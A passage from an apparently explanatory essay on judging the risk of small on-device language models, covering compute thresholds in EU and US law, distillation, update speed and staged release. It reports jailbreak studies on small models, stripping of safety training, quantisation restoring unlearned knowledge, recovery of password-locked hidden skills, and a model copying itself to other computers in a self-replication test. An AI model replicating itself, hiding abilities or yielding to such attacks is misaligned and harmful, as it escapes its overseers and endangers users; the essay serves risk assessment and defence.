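The second claim is easiest to establish when X is a physical resource. A model on a device with no network connection can't contact another computer, whatever the prompt. A small computer that generates 8 tokens per second can produce at most about 690,000 in a day, which rules out any task that needs more in that time. But these limits belong to the device, and anyone who can copy an open-weight model can run it on a faster, connected machine.

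If X is a skill, the second claim again depends on testing, but the testing is easier. An assessor can test whether a model can carry out long plans by giving it hundreds of harmless ones, such as organising a trip or repairing a spreadsheet, without imagining every dangerous plan. If the model fails all of 300 varied tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate on similar tasks. The assessor still has to assume that the dangerous plans are no easier for the model than the harmless ones.

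A model that fails a test of long plans may pass it with a better scaffold. Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right 90% of the time and one wrong step ruins the plan. Its chance of completing a 50-step plan is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If a scaffold detects each failed step and lets the model try once more, and the two attempts are independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 61% of the time. An assessor who wants to rule out the ability to complete long plans therefore has to test with the best scaffold that users are likely to have.

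The first claim can fail because people are poor judges of which skills a task requires. In Fort's experiments, gpt-5.4-nano found kernel bugs although it could not reliably format its answers. The model also may not need X if another model or a person supplies it. In Anthropic's experiment with the simulated Android devices, a large model on a separate server did the planning that small models could not reliably do. An experienced chemist who lacks one piece of information does not need a model that can plan laboratory work.

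A model's general weakness is stronger evidence that it could not complete a task alone than that it could not give a skilled person much help. It is also stronger evidence that the model cannot do long, complicated tasks than that it cannot do short ones. A model that is very bad at long plans may still be good at spotting a flaw in a piece of code, which takes a single answer. Evidence that a model cannot plan gives no reason to think it lacks an untested ability of this kind.

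## Whether small size is evidence of low risk

Since no test can cover abilities that nobody has listed, assessors and lawmakers often use a model's size as a guide to its danger. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a model with high general ability can cause harm on a large scale.
2. General ability depends on a model's size, or on the compute used to train it.
3. This model is small.
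4. It therefore needs little safety assessment.

Small size is more plausible as a guide to low risk than as proof of it. At any one date, larger models tend to be more capable, and in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families they also contained more knowledge about dangerous subjects. Developers know a model's planned size before training, when there is nothing to test. A high size threshold also spares small companies and universities the cost of an assessment. And if new abilities usually appear in the largest models first, assessors who concentrate on those models will know what to look for when models that run on phones gain the same abilities.

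### Thresholds in law

Laws that use this argument measure training compute, not parameters. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider has lighter duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data.

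Two American states set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of models above it to publish a report on each new model. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions. The governor signed the current version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

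California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but did not claim that smaller models are harmless. They acknowledged that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. A California State Assembly committee's analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

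Wanting to spare small companies is a reason to exempt small developers, but not every small model. Google, Apple and Alibaba all make small models, and they can afford to test them. California's revenue limit already spares smaller companies some of the duties. The compute threshold also exempts the largest companies' models that run on phones.

The EU threshold determines which developers have to look for unexpected behaviour. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The developer of a phone model without systemic risk can skip this testing.

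Developers may still test small models voluntarily, as the Gemma Team did, but its tests for forbidden content mostly measured tendencies and not capabilities.

### A model with four billion parameters

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a dense model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

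Suppose a developer trains a phone model with 4 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 1/12 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/116 of the American one. The next table gives the result for models of other sizes trained on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | Training compute | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
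| 1 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2% | 0.2% |
| 4 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 9% | 0.9% |
| 8 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 1.7% |
| 27 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 5.8% |

All four would count as general-purpose models in the EU, but none would reach the threshold for systemic risk. To reach it, the 4-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 417 trillion tokens. In practice, these thresholds exempt nearly every model that fits on a phone.

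### What the calculation leaves out

A small model can use as much training compute as a much larger one. If a small model is trained with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, it uses as much compute as the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends for a model with about 85 billion parameters. Someone who relies on the parameter count will greatly underestimate the size of the project.

Compute can also be misleading for mixture-of-experts models. The formula uses active parameters, so a model like the 25.2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 would need slightly less compute than the dense model in the example, even though it has over six times as many parameters for storing facts.

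The biggest omission concerns distillation. Suppose the phone model learns from a teacher with 500 billion parameters, itself trained on 36 trillion tokens. The teacher's training took about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold. If the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities for a tenth of the student's training text, running it takes another

2 × (500 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

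That is about four times the compute used to train the student. The student benefits from all of this work, but the calculation of its own training compute leaves it out.

Fine-tuning adds so little compute that including it hardly changes the total. The American laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that this could push a model over the threshold. That could happen to a model already close to the threshold, but the 4-billion-parameter model would need over 100 times its original training compute to reach it. Yet fine-tuning on a single worked example often recovered most of a password-locked model's hidden skill.

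Training compute also does not include the computation used to run a model. A 3-billion-parameter model given repeated attempts and guided search did better at competition mathematics than a 405-billion-parameter model given a single attempt. The *Code of Practice* tells signatories to consider the computing resources available when a model runs.

### Distilled and modified models

New York briefly had a rule for distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. It defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities" (quoted in Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

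The clause might not have covered many phone models anyway. If a graphics card costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training the 4-billion-parameter student would take 600,000 card-hours and cost $1.2 million. Running the teacher would add $5 million. The clause would have applied only if the cost of distillation included running the teacher.

The March 2026 amendment removed the clause. According to Cooley, most of the changes brought the law into line with California's, which has never had such a rule. The clause would have been hard to enforce because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer distilled a model, as the conflicting accounts of Gemini Nano 4 and Apple's models show.

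The remaining wording could treat two equally capable small models differently, because it counts the compute of the original training run plus any later modifications. Read literally, it would count the teacher's 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP toward a pruned version of the 500-billion-parameter teacher, making the pruned model a frontier model. A student trained from random weights would be exempt because only its own training compute would count, even if it had learned the same skills from the same teacher.

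The EU's rule for modified models depends on who modifies them. A company that adapts another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. When the original developer continues training its own model, the result always counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

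Fine-tuning the model in the example with a third of its original compute would take 12 trillion tokens. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o give malicious answers would total about 3 million tokens if each were 500 tokens long, one four-millionth as many. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits takes almost no training compute, but it can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

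Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third rule as an indication of whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rule is a poor indication of changes in capability, because some of the largest changes take very little compute.

### When a parent's assessment carries over

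The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets signatories rely on an earlier assessment if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", because assessing every version from scratch would waste effort. Signatories make this comparison separately for each systemic risk. If the model qualifies for a particular risk, they do not have to arrange independent external evaluations of that risk.

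The talk *The EU Code of Practice* uses Anthropic's Claude models as an example. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two.

A reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to consider its risk unacceptable. The exception for older models is a weakness because a signatory could use a reference model that was never fully assessed.

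The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk.
- It has no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

Signatories have to leave a margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, they have six months to find another or complete the work they skipped.

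These rules cover only models with systemic risk, but the three conditions are a good checklist for phone models. A compressed model will usually meet the benchmark condition, since compression tends to lower scores. It may still fail the others, for example if rounding brings back dangerous knowledge that the developer removed by unlearning.

Compression can also create new ways to cause harm. When Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to other computers in Palisade Research's experiment, it needed machines with data-centre graphics cards. A 3.9 GB version could run on far more devices. If it kept enough of the original's hacking ability, it might spread more easily than the original, even if it scored lower on every benchmark.

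The type of release matters too. Under the code, assessors must put at least as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. If they tested the parent only with prompts and tools because it runs on its provider's servers, the results do not apply to a small open-weight version. That version can also be run without the filters and monitoring on the provider's servers.

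If a thoroughly tested parent model can't do something, a version made only by rounding its weights probably can't either. That inference is weaker after fine-tuning or distillation, because the new data or a second teacher model may supply the missing skill. Assessors should repeat tests of a model's tendencies after any further training.

### How long small models stay behind

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. In the estimate by Xiao and colleagues, the number of parameters needed for a given average benchmark result halves about every 3.5 months. If a task needs 750 billion parameters today, a model with 30 billion could do it after

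3.5 × log₂(750 ÷ 30) ≈ 16 months

This is an average for general benchmarks, and any single ability may take much more or less time. The compute needed for a given ability also falls more slowly than the number of parameters needed, because developers train small models on more text.

In Palisade's replication test, Qwen3.6-27B did far better than Claude Opus 4, a leading model of the year before. Someone who inferred in 2025 that small models were safe, because even the best models usually failed, would have been wrong within about a year.

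California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. At the estimated rate, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance would fall about elevenfold between reviews. The law directs the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on the most advanced models. That would be a reason to raise the threshold as those models advance, even though smaller models are gaining abilities that used to be dangerous mainly in large ones.

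The EU's legal definition of systemic risk has a similar problem, because the risk has to come from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose the best models of 2026 can help someone attack a power grid, and a model that runs on a phone can do the same in 2028. By then the best models will probably be far more capable, so the phone model may not meet the definition, but the danger will have fallen only if power companies have improved their defences.

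The delay between large and small models gaining an ability gives people time to prepare. Once a large model shows a dangerous ability, assessors can write a test for it and run it on each new small model. Zhou and Freeman's work on self-replication could provide this kind of early warning, but a developer that skips the test because its models are small will not notice when they gain the ability.

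### Which dangers size helps to predict

Some large-scale harms, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a long unsupervised cyberattack, require high general ability. Small size is reasonable evidence that a model does not pose these dangers, because small models store fewer facts and have been worse at combining many steps.

Small size is much weaker evidence of low risk on short tasks that depend on a procedure, such as recognising a software flaw, because these tasks do not require a model that is good at everything.

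A limited ability can also cause great harm if enough devices have it. Suppose thieves discover how to make a phone assistant reveal one-time bank codes. The assistant runs on 100 million phones, and they steal $1,000 from one user in 50. The total loss is

100,000,000 × 1/50 × $1,000 = $2 billion

The California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a "single incident". Two million separate thefts involving the same model would probably not qualify, even if the model were above the compute threshold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists a model's number of users and the ease of removing its safeguards among the possible sources of systemic risk, and both can be high for models that run on phones.

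The value of size as evidence also depends on what else the assessor knows. Suppose 40% of large models and 4% of small ones can do a certain dangerous task. A model's size is then strong evidence for an assessor who knows nothing else about it, but adds little once the assessor has tested it thoroughly on the task.

Size would therefore be most useful as evidence about abilities that no one has tested. But nobody knows the two percentages for these abilities, because researchers have to name an ability before they can measure how it varies with size. An assessor who uses size as evidence against an unlisted ability is assuming that it follows the same pattern as the listed ones. That assumption is more plausible for abilities that need a lot of knowledge or planning than for the many short tasks a model might be able to do.

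### Abilities that are already available elsewhere

Developers can accept that a small model has a dangerous ability and still argue that releasing it does little harm, because people can already get the same help elsewhere. On this view, the assessor should estimate the marginal risk:

marginal risk = probability of harm if the model is released − probability of harm if it is not

If a criminal can already download a model that is better at writing malware, releasing a weaker one may change very little. Assessors who ignored the alternatives would blame the new model for harm that would have happened anyway.

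The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not require signatories to follow its security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, provided that the downloadable one is better at the thief's intended task. But a model that is less capable overall can still be better at a particular task. In Palisade's test, the 122-billion-parameter model took control of the target slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B, but was worse at copying the weights afterwards.

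California and New York use a narrower comparison. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can point to a textbook, but not to a competitor's chatbot. This prevents a series of releases from excusing one another. If each of ten releases raises the probability of some harm by 5% of its current value, every developer can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the probability by

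1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

A small model's marginal risk is low only if the alternative is as easy to use for the same purpose. A commercial model may have the same ability as a model that runs on a phone, but its provider can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. A small open-weight model that runs offline has none of these obstacles, so its marginal risk can be substantial even when it is much less capable than the best commercial models.

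Marginal risk is most useful for judging deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose among models. It is much less relevant to accidents. If a mail assistant sends a customer's password to a stranger, the customer is no better off because other assistants could have done the same. The relevant comparison is with whatever the customer would have used otherwise, which may be an ordinary mail program that cannot send anything on its own.

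The argument also works only for abilities that someone has identified. To show that an ability is already available, a developer has to name it and find another model or source that provides it. If nobody knows the new model has an ability, nobody will have checked whether it is available elsewhere.

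## Deciding whether to deploy on devices

A developer has to decide whether to release a small model knowing that it may have abilities nobody has found. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it and replace it when something goes wrong. Once the model is on people's phones, the developer may be unable to do either.

### What the developer loses

A provider can trace the requests that reach its servers, but not those made to a model running offline. This makes misuse much harder to track, as Wang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* Users may have no record either. A reviewer who ran Gemma 4 in Google's demonstration app complained that the app did not save chats (Android Authority, *Google's underrated AI app unlocked 3 amazing on-device AI tools*). If the model had done something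 alarming, the reviewer could have described it only from memory.

A provider that runs a model on its own servers cannot always see how people use it. Google is adding an opt-in feature to its Messages app that sends messages to its servers to check them for scams. According to Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*, the servers process the messages in a secure space that even Google cannot look into. Google could replace a faulty model quickly, but it would still depend on users to report the fault.

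On devices, fixes may arrive slowly and unevenly. The rollout of new features gives a rough idea of how unevenly, although new features often need newer hardware than a fix would. Droid Life's *Google Messages Update* (2026) reports that the server-based scam check will work on Google's Pixel 6 and later phones, while a new on-device check of suspicious links needs a Pixel 10 or later. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, scam detection for phone calls works on the Pixel 6 and later in the United States but only on the Pixel 9 and later in twelve other countries.

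The same model can also run much faster on one phone than on another. When Android Authority's reviewer gave Gemma 4 the same audio on two phones, it responded in under a second on an iPhone Air but took more than ten seconds on a Pixel 10 Pro, because the app could not use the Pixel's faster chips. A developer that ships three quantised versions of a model for four kinds of chip has 12 combinations to test, before counting versions of the surrounding software.

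Finally, after release, users can retrain an open-weight model, and app makers can connect new tools to it. If an assistant already has ten tools, adding an eleventh creates ten new pairs of tools that nobody has tested together.

### Phones, downloads and appliances

With a closed model in a managed phone system, the developer and the phone's maker control the weights, the permissions and the updates. They can withdraw a feature or send out a corrected model, even if some phones get it late.

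The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. Almost the same model can also run on phones where the developer can update it, as with Gemini Nano 4, which is based on the open-weight Gemma 4 models. If someone found a dangerous ability in Gemma 4 E2B, Google could correct Nano 4 on the phones it supports, but every downloaded copy of E2B would keep the ability.

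A model inside a machine or appliance usually has few inputs and outputs, which limits what it can do. But suppose a manufacturer puts one in a heating controller that has no internet connection and stays in service for 15 years. If the model can turn the heating on, its mistakes have physical effects. Fixing it might require a technician's visit, and the owner might not know that the controller contains a language model.

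### A fleet of ten million devices

An invented example shows how much the speed of updates matters. Suppose a model runs on 10 million devices, each device makes 10 requests a day, and one request in a million sets off a harmful ability that nobody foresaw:

10,000,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 events a day

A thousand random test requests would have had only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Once the developer knows about the ability, a server fix that takes 3 days allows 300 more events. On devices, suppose a fix is ready at once and half of the remaining devices install it every 30 days. The number of events per day then halves every 30 days, and the total still to come is

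100 × 30 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 4,300

The next table shows how the total changes with the speed of updates.

| What happens after discovery | Further events |
|---|---|
| The developer fixes its servers in 3 days | 300 |
| Half the remaining devices update every 7 days | about 1,000 |
| Half the remaining devices update every 30 days | about 4,300 |
| The same, but 5% of devices never update | about 4,100, plus 5 a day |
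| No device updates | 100 a day |

If the devices that never update stayed in use, they would cause as many events in two and a quarter years as all the other devices combined. Unmanaged copies of an open-weight model belong in the last row of the table, but nobody knows how many there are.

The calculation assumes that all devices are used equally often, that the fix removes the ability completely, and that people who update late make the same kinds of request as everyone else. It also assumes that people trigger the ability only by accident. Once news of it spreads, some may trigger it on purpose. If 1,000 people with unpatched phones did so once a day, events would rise from 100 a day to about 1,100 while the developer was sending out the fix.

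These totals leave out the time before discovery. If users report one event in 1,000, the first report will arrive after an average of 10 days and about 1,000 events. Discovery could take much longer with deliberate misuse, because the people misusing the model will not report it.

### How well small models refuse

A model's own refusals might prevent some of this harm. Researchers test them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 13% of plain harmful questions. Five jailbreak methods raised the average to 31%, with individual models ranging from 7% to 50%. The model that reached 50% had been the safest on plain questions, with a rate of 0.8%.

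Some models resisted certain attacks only because they were too weak to understand them. When an attack disguised the request, these models produced meaningless text, which counted as harmless. A more capable version of the same model might understand the request and answer it. This may explain why, in one family of three models, jailbreaks succeeded more often on average as size increased, although Yi and colleagues conclude that smaller models are generally less secure.

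In a larger study, Wang and colleagues tested 12 attack methods on 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average against 36 of the models, and 22 models complied with more than half of the plain harmful requests. The two studies used different models and questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues found that differences in training mattered more than size. They did not test tools or planning, so their results do not show how well an assistant would refuse to send a fraudulent email.

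Making a model more capable can weaken its refusals. Yi and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a version distilled on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version gave harmful answers to 47% of plain harmful questions, compared with 6% for Llama 3. But in the one 1.5-billion-parameter model they tested for quantisation, the quantised versions resisted jailbreaks about as well as the original.

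The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise dangerous requests, as a filter to protect four small models from two kinds of jailbreak. The attacks' success rates fell from between 20% and 80% to no more than 2%. However, the researchers used the same model to judge whether attacks had succeeded, so anything it tends to overlook could have made the filter look more effective than it was. Llama Guard 3 also has 8 billion parameters, more than any of the models it was protecting. Even at 4 bits per weight, the filter and a 4-billion-parameter assistant would together fill the roughly 6 GB that an app can use on a 12 GB iPhone, leaving no room for the text being processed.

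Better safety training takes up no extra memory on the phone. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) automated this training for four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their program writes requests aimed at a model's current weaknesses, uses other models to score the answers for safety and helpfulness, and trains the model to prefer the better answers. It then looks for new weaknesses and repeats the process.

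On hostile requests, the models' safety scores improved by 41% on average and their helpfulness fell by 9%. Some loss is inevitable because refusing a harmful request counts as unhelpful. On harmless requests, helpfulness fell by 4%. The models also scored 17% better on safety than versions trained on a much larger set of examples labelled by people. But Saha and colleagues had first removed the original safety training from all four models. They warn that the gains may differ for a model that still has it, and that their method reduces risk but does not guarantee safety.

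After Saha and colleagues removed the models' safety training as a preparatory step, the models' scores on general tests stayed within about 1% of the originals on average. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can therefore remove its refusals and keep nearly all of its abilities.

Refusals sometimes prevent misuse of an ability that nobody anticipated. A model might refuse to help with a theft because the request sounds criminal, even if its developer never imagined the method. But refusals do not help when the request sounds innocent, as with the phone assistant that reads bank codes aloud.

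### What users gain

Developers often put a model on a phone to protect users' privacy, but that privacy also prevents monitoring. In October 2026, Google DeepMind and Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) announced a scam detector that runs entirely on the phone. GovTech opened it to public testing on 4 November as an Android app called AntiScam Pango, according to The Straits Times' *New GovTech-Google DeepMind app flags potential scams by analysing incoming messages* (2026).

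With the user's permission, Pango reads notifications from WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS. Lianhe Zaobao's *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026) explains that the app does not open the stored chats but links successive messages from the same sender. Clubic's *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs* describes a two-stage design in which a light program checks each message for warning signs and, if it finds any, a specialised Gemma model examines more of the conversation. This could expose a fake recruiter who chats pleasantly for several days before asking for an application fee.

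WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in the conversation can read them. A server therefore cannot check them for scams unless someone sends it a copy, but the recipient's phone can. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister responsible for cybersecurity, made this case for the project in CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices*, saying that devices could help people avoid losses while their messages stay private.

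The possible benefit is large. Singapore lost S$410.6 million to scams in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users*. Nobody yet knows how much of this loss Pango would prevent. When Clubic reported on it in October, Google had not published detailed figures on Pango's accuracy or false alarms.

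On-device models also work without an internet connection. Android Authority's reviewer used Gemma 4 offline to learn useful phrases on a flight to Thailand, and later to translate menus and signs without using mobile data. People with poor connections or little money for data probably gain the most, and they miss these benefits if a developer keeps its models on servers. Running models on devices also saves the developer the cost of running a server for every request.

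### Protection against abilities nobody has named

Developers can keep many of these benefits and still reduce the harm from an unanticipated capability. The table compares five measures by whether someone has to identify the capability in advance and by how well the measures remain effective in each setting.

| Measure | Must someone name the ability first? | Managed phone | Downloaded model | Appliance |
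|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions and tools | No | Works | Only if the user keeps the limits | Works |
| Choosing a narrower model | No | Works | Until someone retrains it | Works |
| Testing the exact version shipped | Mostly | Works | Does not cover altered copies | Works |
| Staged release | No, but someone has to notice it | Works | Only before publication | Slow |
| Updates and incident reports | Before the fix, but not before release | Works unevenly | Old copies remain | Often difficult |

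Limiting a model's permissions reduces the risk from unanticipated capabilities because it restricts what the model can affect. Pango warns users and explains its suspicions but does not block or delete messages. If its model turned out to be very good at writing scam messages, it could do little harm with this ability because it has no means of sending them. If GovTech later let the app reply to messages, the same ability would become dangerous, even though the model had not changed. A developer should therefore treat every new tool as a new release and assess the model again.

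The phone's operating system has to enforce limits on what the model can do, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt not to send mail. The system can also cap how often the model acts. An assistant that can send only five messages an hour cannot send thousands of scam messages overnight from one phone. In a heating controller, a separate thermostat that cuts the power at a fixed temperature will work even if the model fails in a way nobody imagined. But such limits cannot stop a model from showing its user dangerous instructions, because showing text is what most assistants are for.

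A narrower model gives stronger protection. A scam detector that can output only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" cannot explain how to make a poison. A general model fine-tuned to detect scams is not this narrow, since it probably still has most of its other skills. The developer can limit its behavior by having the app discard everything except those two answers, but users would then lose the explanations that Pango gives. Filtering the pretraining data also makes a model narrower, but only in subjects someone has thought to remove.

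Testing the exact version shipped can reveal that compression has brought back knowledge the developer tried to remove. Most such tests cover only abilities named in advance. An assessor can find some changes that nobody predicted by giving the original and the shipped version the same few thousand varied requests and examining any large differences in their answers. This comparison can't reveal an unknown ability that both versions share.

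In a staged release, real users try things that the testers didn't think of. Suppose the developer in the fleet example first releases the model to 1% of the devices for 30 days. There will be about one event a day, or 30 in all, compared with 3,000 if all 10 million devices had the model. If users report one event in 100, the developer has a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, chance of hearing of at least one. If they report one in ten, the chance is about 96%. Without a good way for users to report problems, the developer will probably hear of none and believe that the model is working safely.

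GovTech is collecting feedback during Pango's public test. Message content reaches GovTech's servers only if the user chooses to report it, so GovTech will learn mostly about problems that users notice. For an open-weight model, the developer can give selected testers access before publishing the weights. After publication, the developer can no longer expand access in stages, because a single download is enough for people to make unlimited copies.

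A duty to provide updates would shorten the long tail in the fleet calculation. To be useful, it would have to specify how long the developer must support a device and what share of devices a fix must reach. Developers can also build in a remote switch that turns off a feature while they prepare a fix, though it would not reach phones that stay offline. If every phone checked the switch once a day, there would be hundreds of further events, as there are with a server.

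Incident reporting works best if the form does not make people choose from a list of known dangers. A box for "it did something I didn't know it could do" would help. Companies that build on the same parent model should also share reports, because a problem in one product may exist in all of them. Teo makes a similar argument about fighting scams, where no single organisation sees the whole chain of events and a warning in one place should trigger action elsewhere.

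### Precaution against release

People who favour precaution argue that a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back dangerous weights once it has published them. The harm may also fall on people who don't benefit from the model, such as someone who loses money to a worm or a fraud without ever having used it. They conclude that, since nobody can estimate how likely an unknown ability is, the developer should wait until it knows more.

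One argument for release is that, during a delay, people keep losing money to scams that a detector might have caught. Waiting also helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and further tests may miss the ability as earlier ones did. Releasing a model can be a better way to learn about it. Fort and Palisade Research could examine small models for hacking abilities because the models' developers had published the weights.

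The disagreement can be set out as a comparison. Let p be the probability that a model has a serious unforeseen ability, q the chance that further testing would find it and lead to a fix, H the harm if the developer releases the model without that fix, and B the benefit people lose during the delay. Delay is worthwhile if

p × q × H > B

Suppose an on-device detector would prevent 1% of Singapore's scam losses. If losses continued at the rate of early 2026, delaying the detector by six months would cost about S$4.1 million. Suppose also that an unforeseen ability would cause S$410 million of harm if nobody could withdraw the model, but S$20 million if the developer could correct it quickly.

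If further testing were certain to find the ability, delay would be worthwhile for the irreversible release when p is above 1%, and for the reversible one when p is above about 20%. If testing had only a 10% chance of finding it, the first threshold would rise to 10% and the second to over 200%, so no probability could justify delaying the reversible release. Both harm figures are invented, and the comparison measures everything in money, including injuries. But it shows that people who agree about how likely a surprise is can still disagree about release because some are thinking of a reversible release and others of an irreversible one.

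The precautionary argument is therefore strongest against publishing weights, and much weaker against a closed model that can only display text on phones that update within days. It also supports measures other than delay, because a developer that knows nothing about p can still reduce H by withholding a tool, or by offering the model in a managed phone system before publishing the weights. If extra time is unlikely to reveal anything, these limits will do more good than another six months of the same tests.

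Several facts that matter here are easier to find out than p. A phone maker can measure how quickly its devices update and how many never do. It also knows how many people use the model, what the model can access, and whether a remote switch works. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't find out any of this, because it can't count the copies or see what people have connected to them. The decision then depends much more on p, which nobody knows how to measure.
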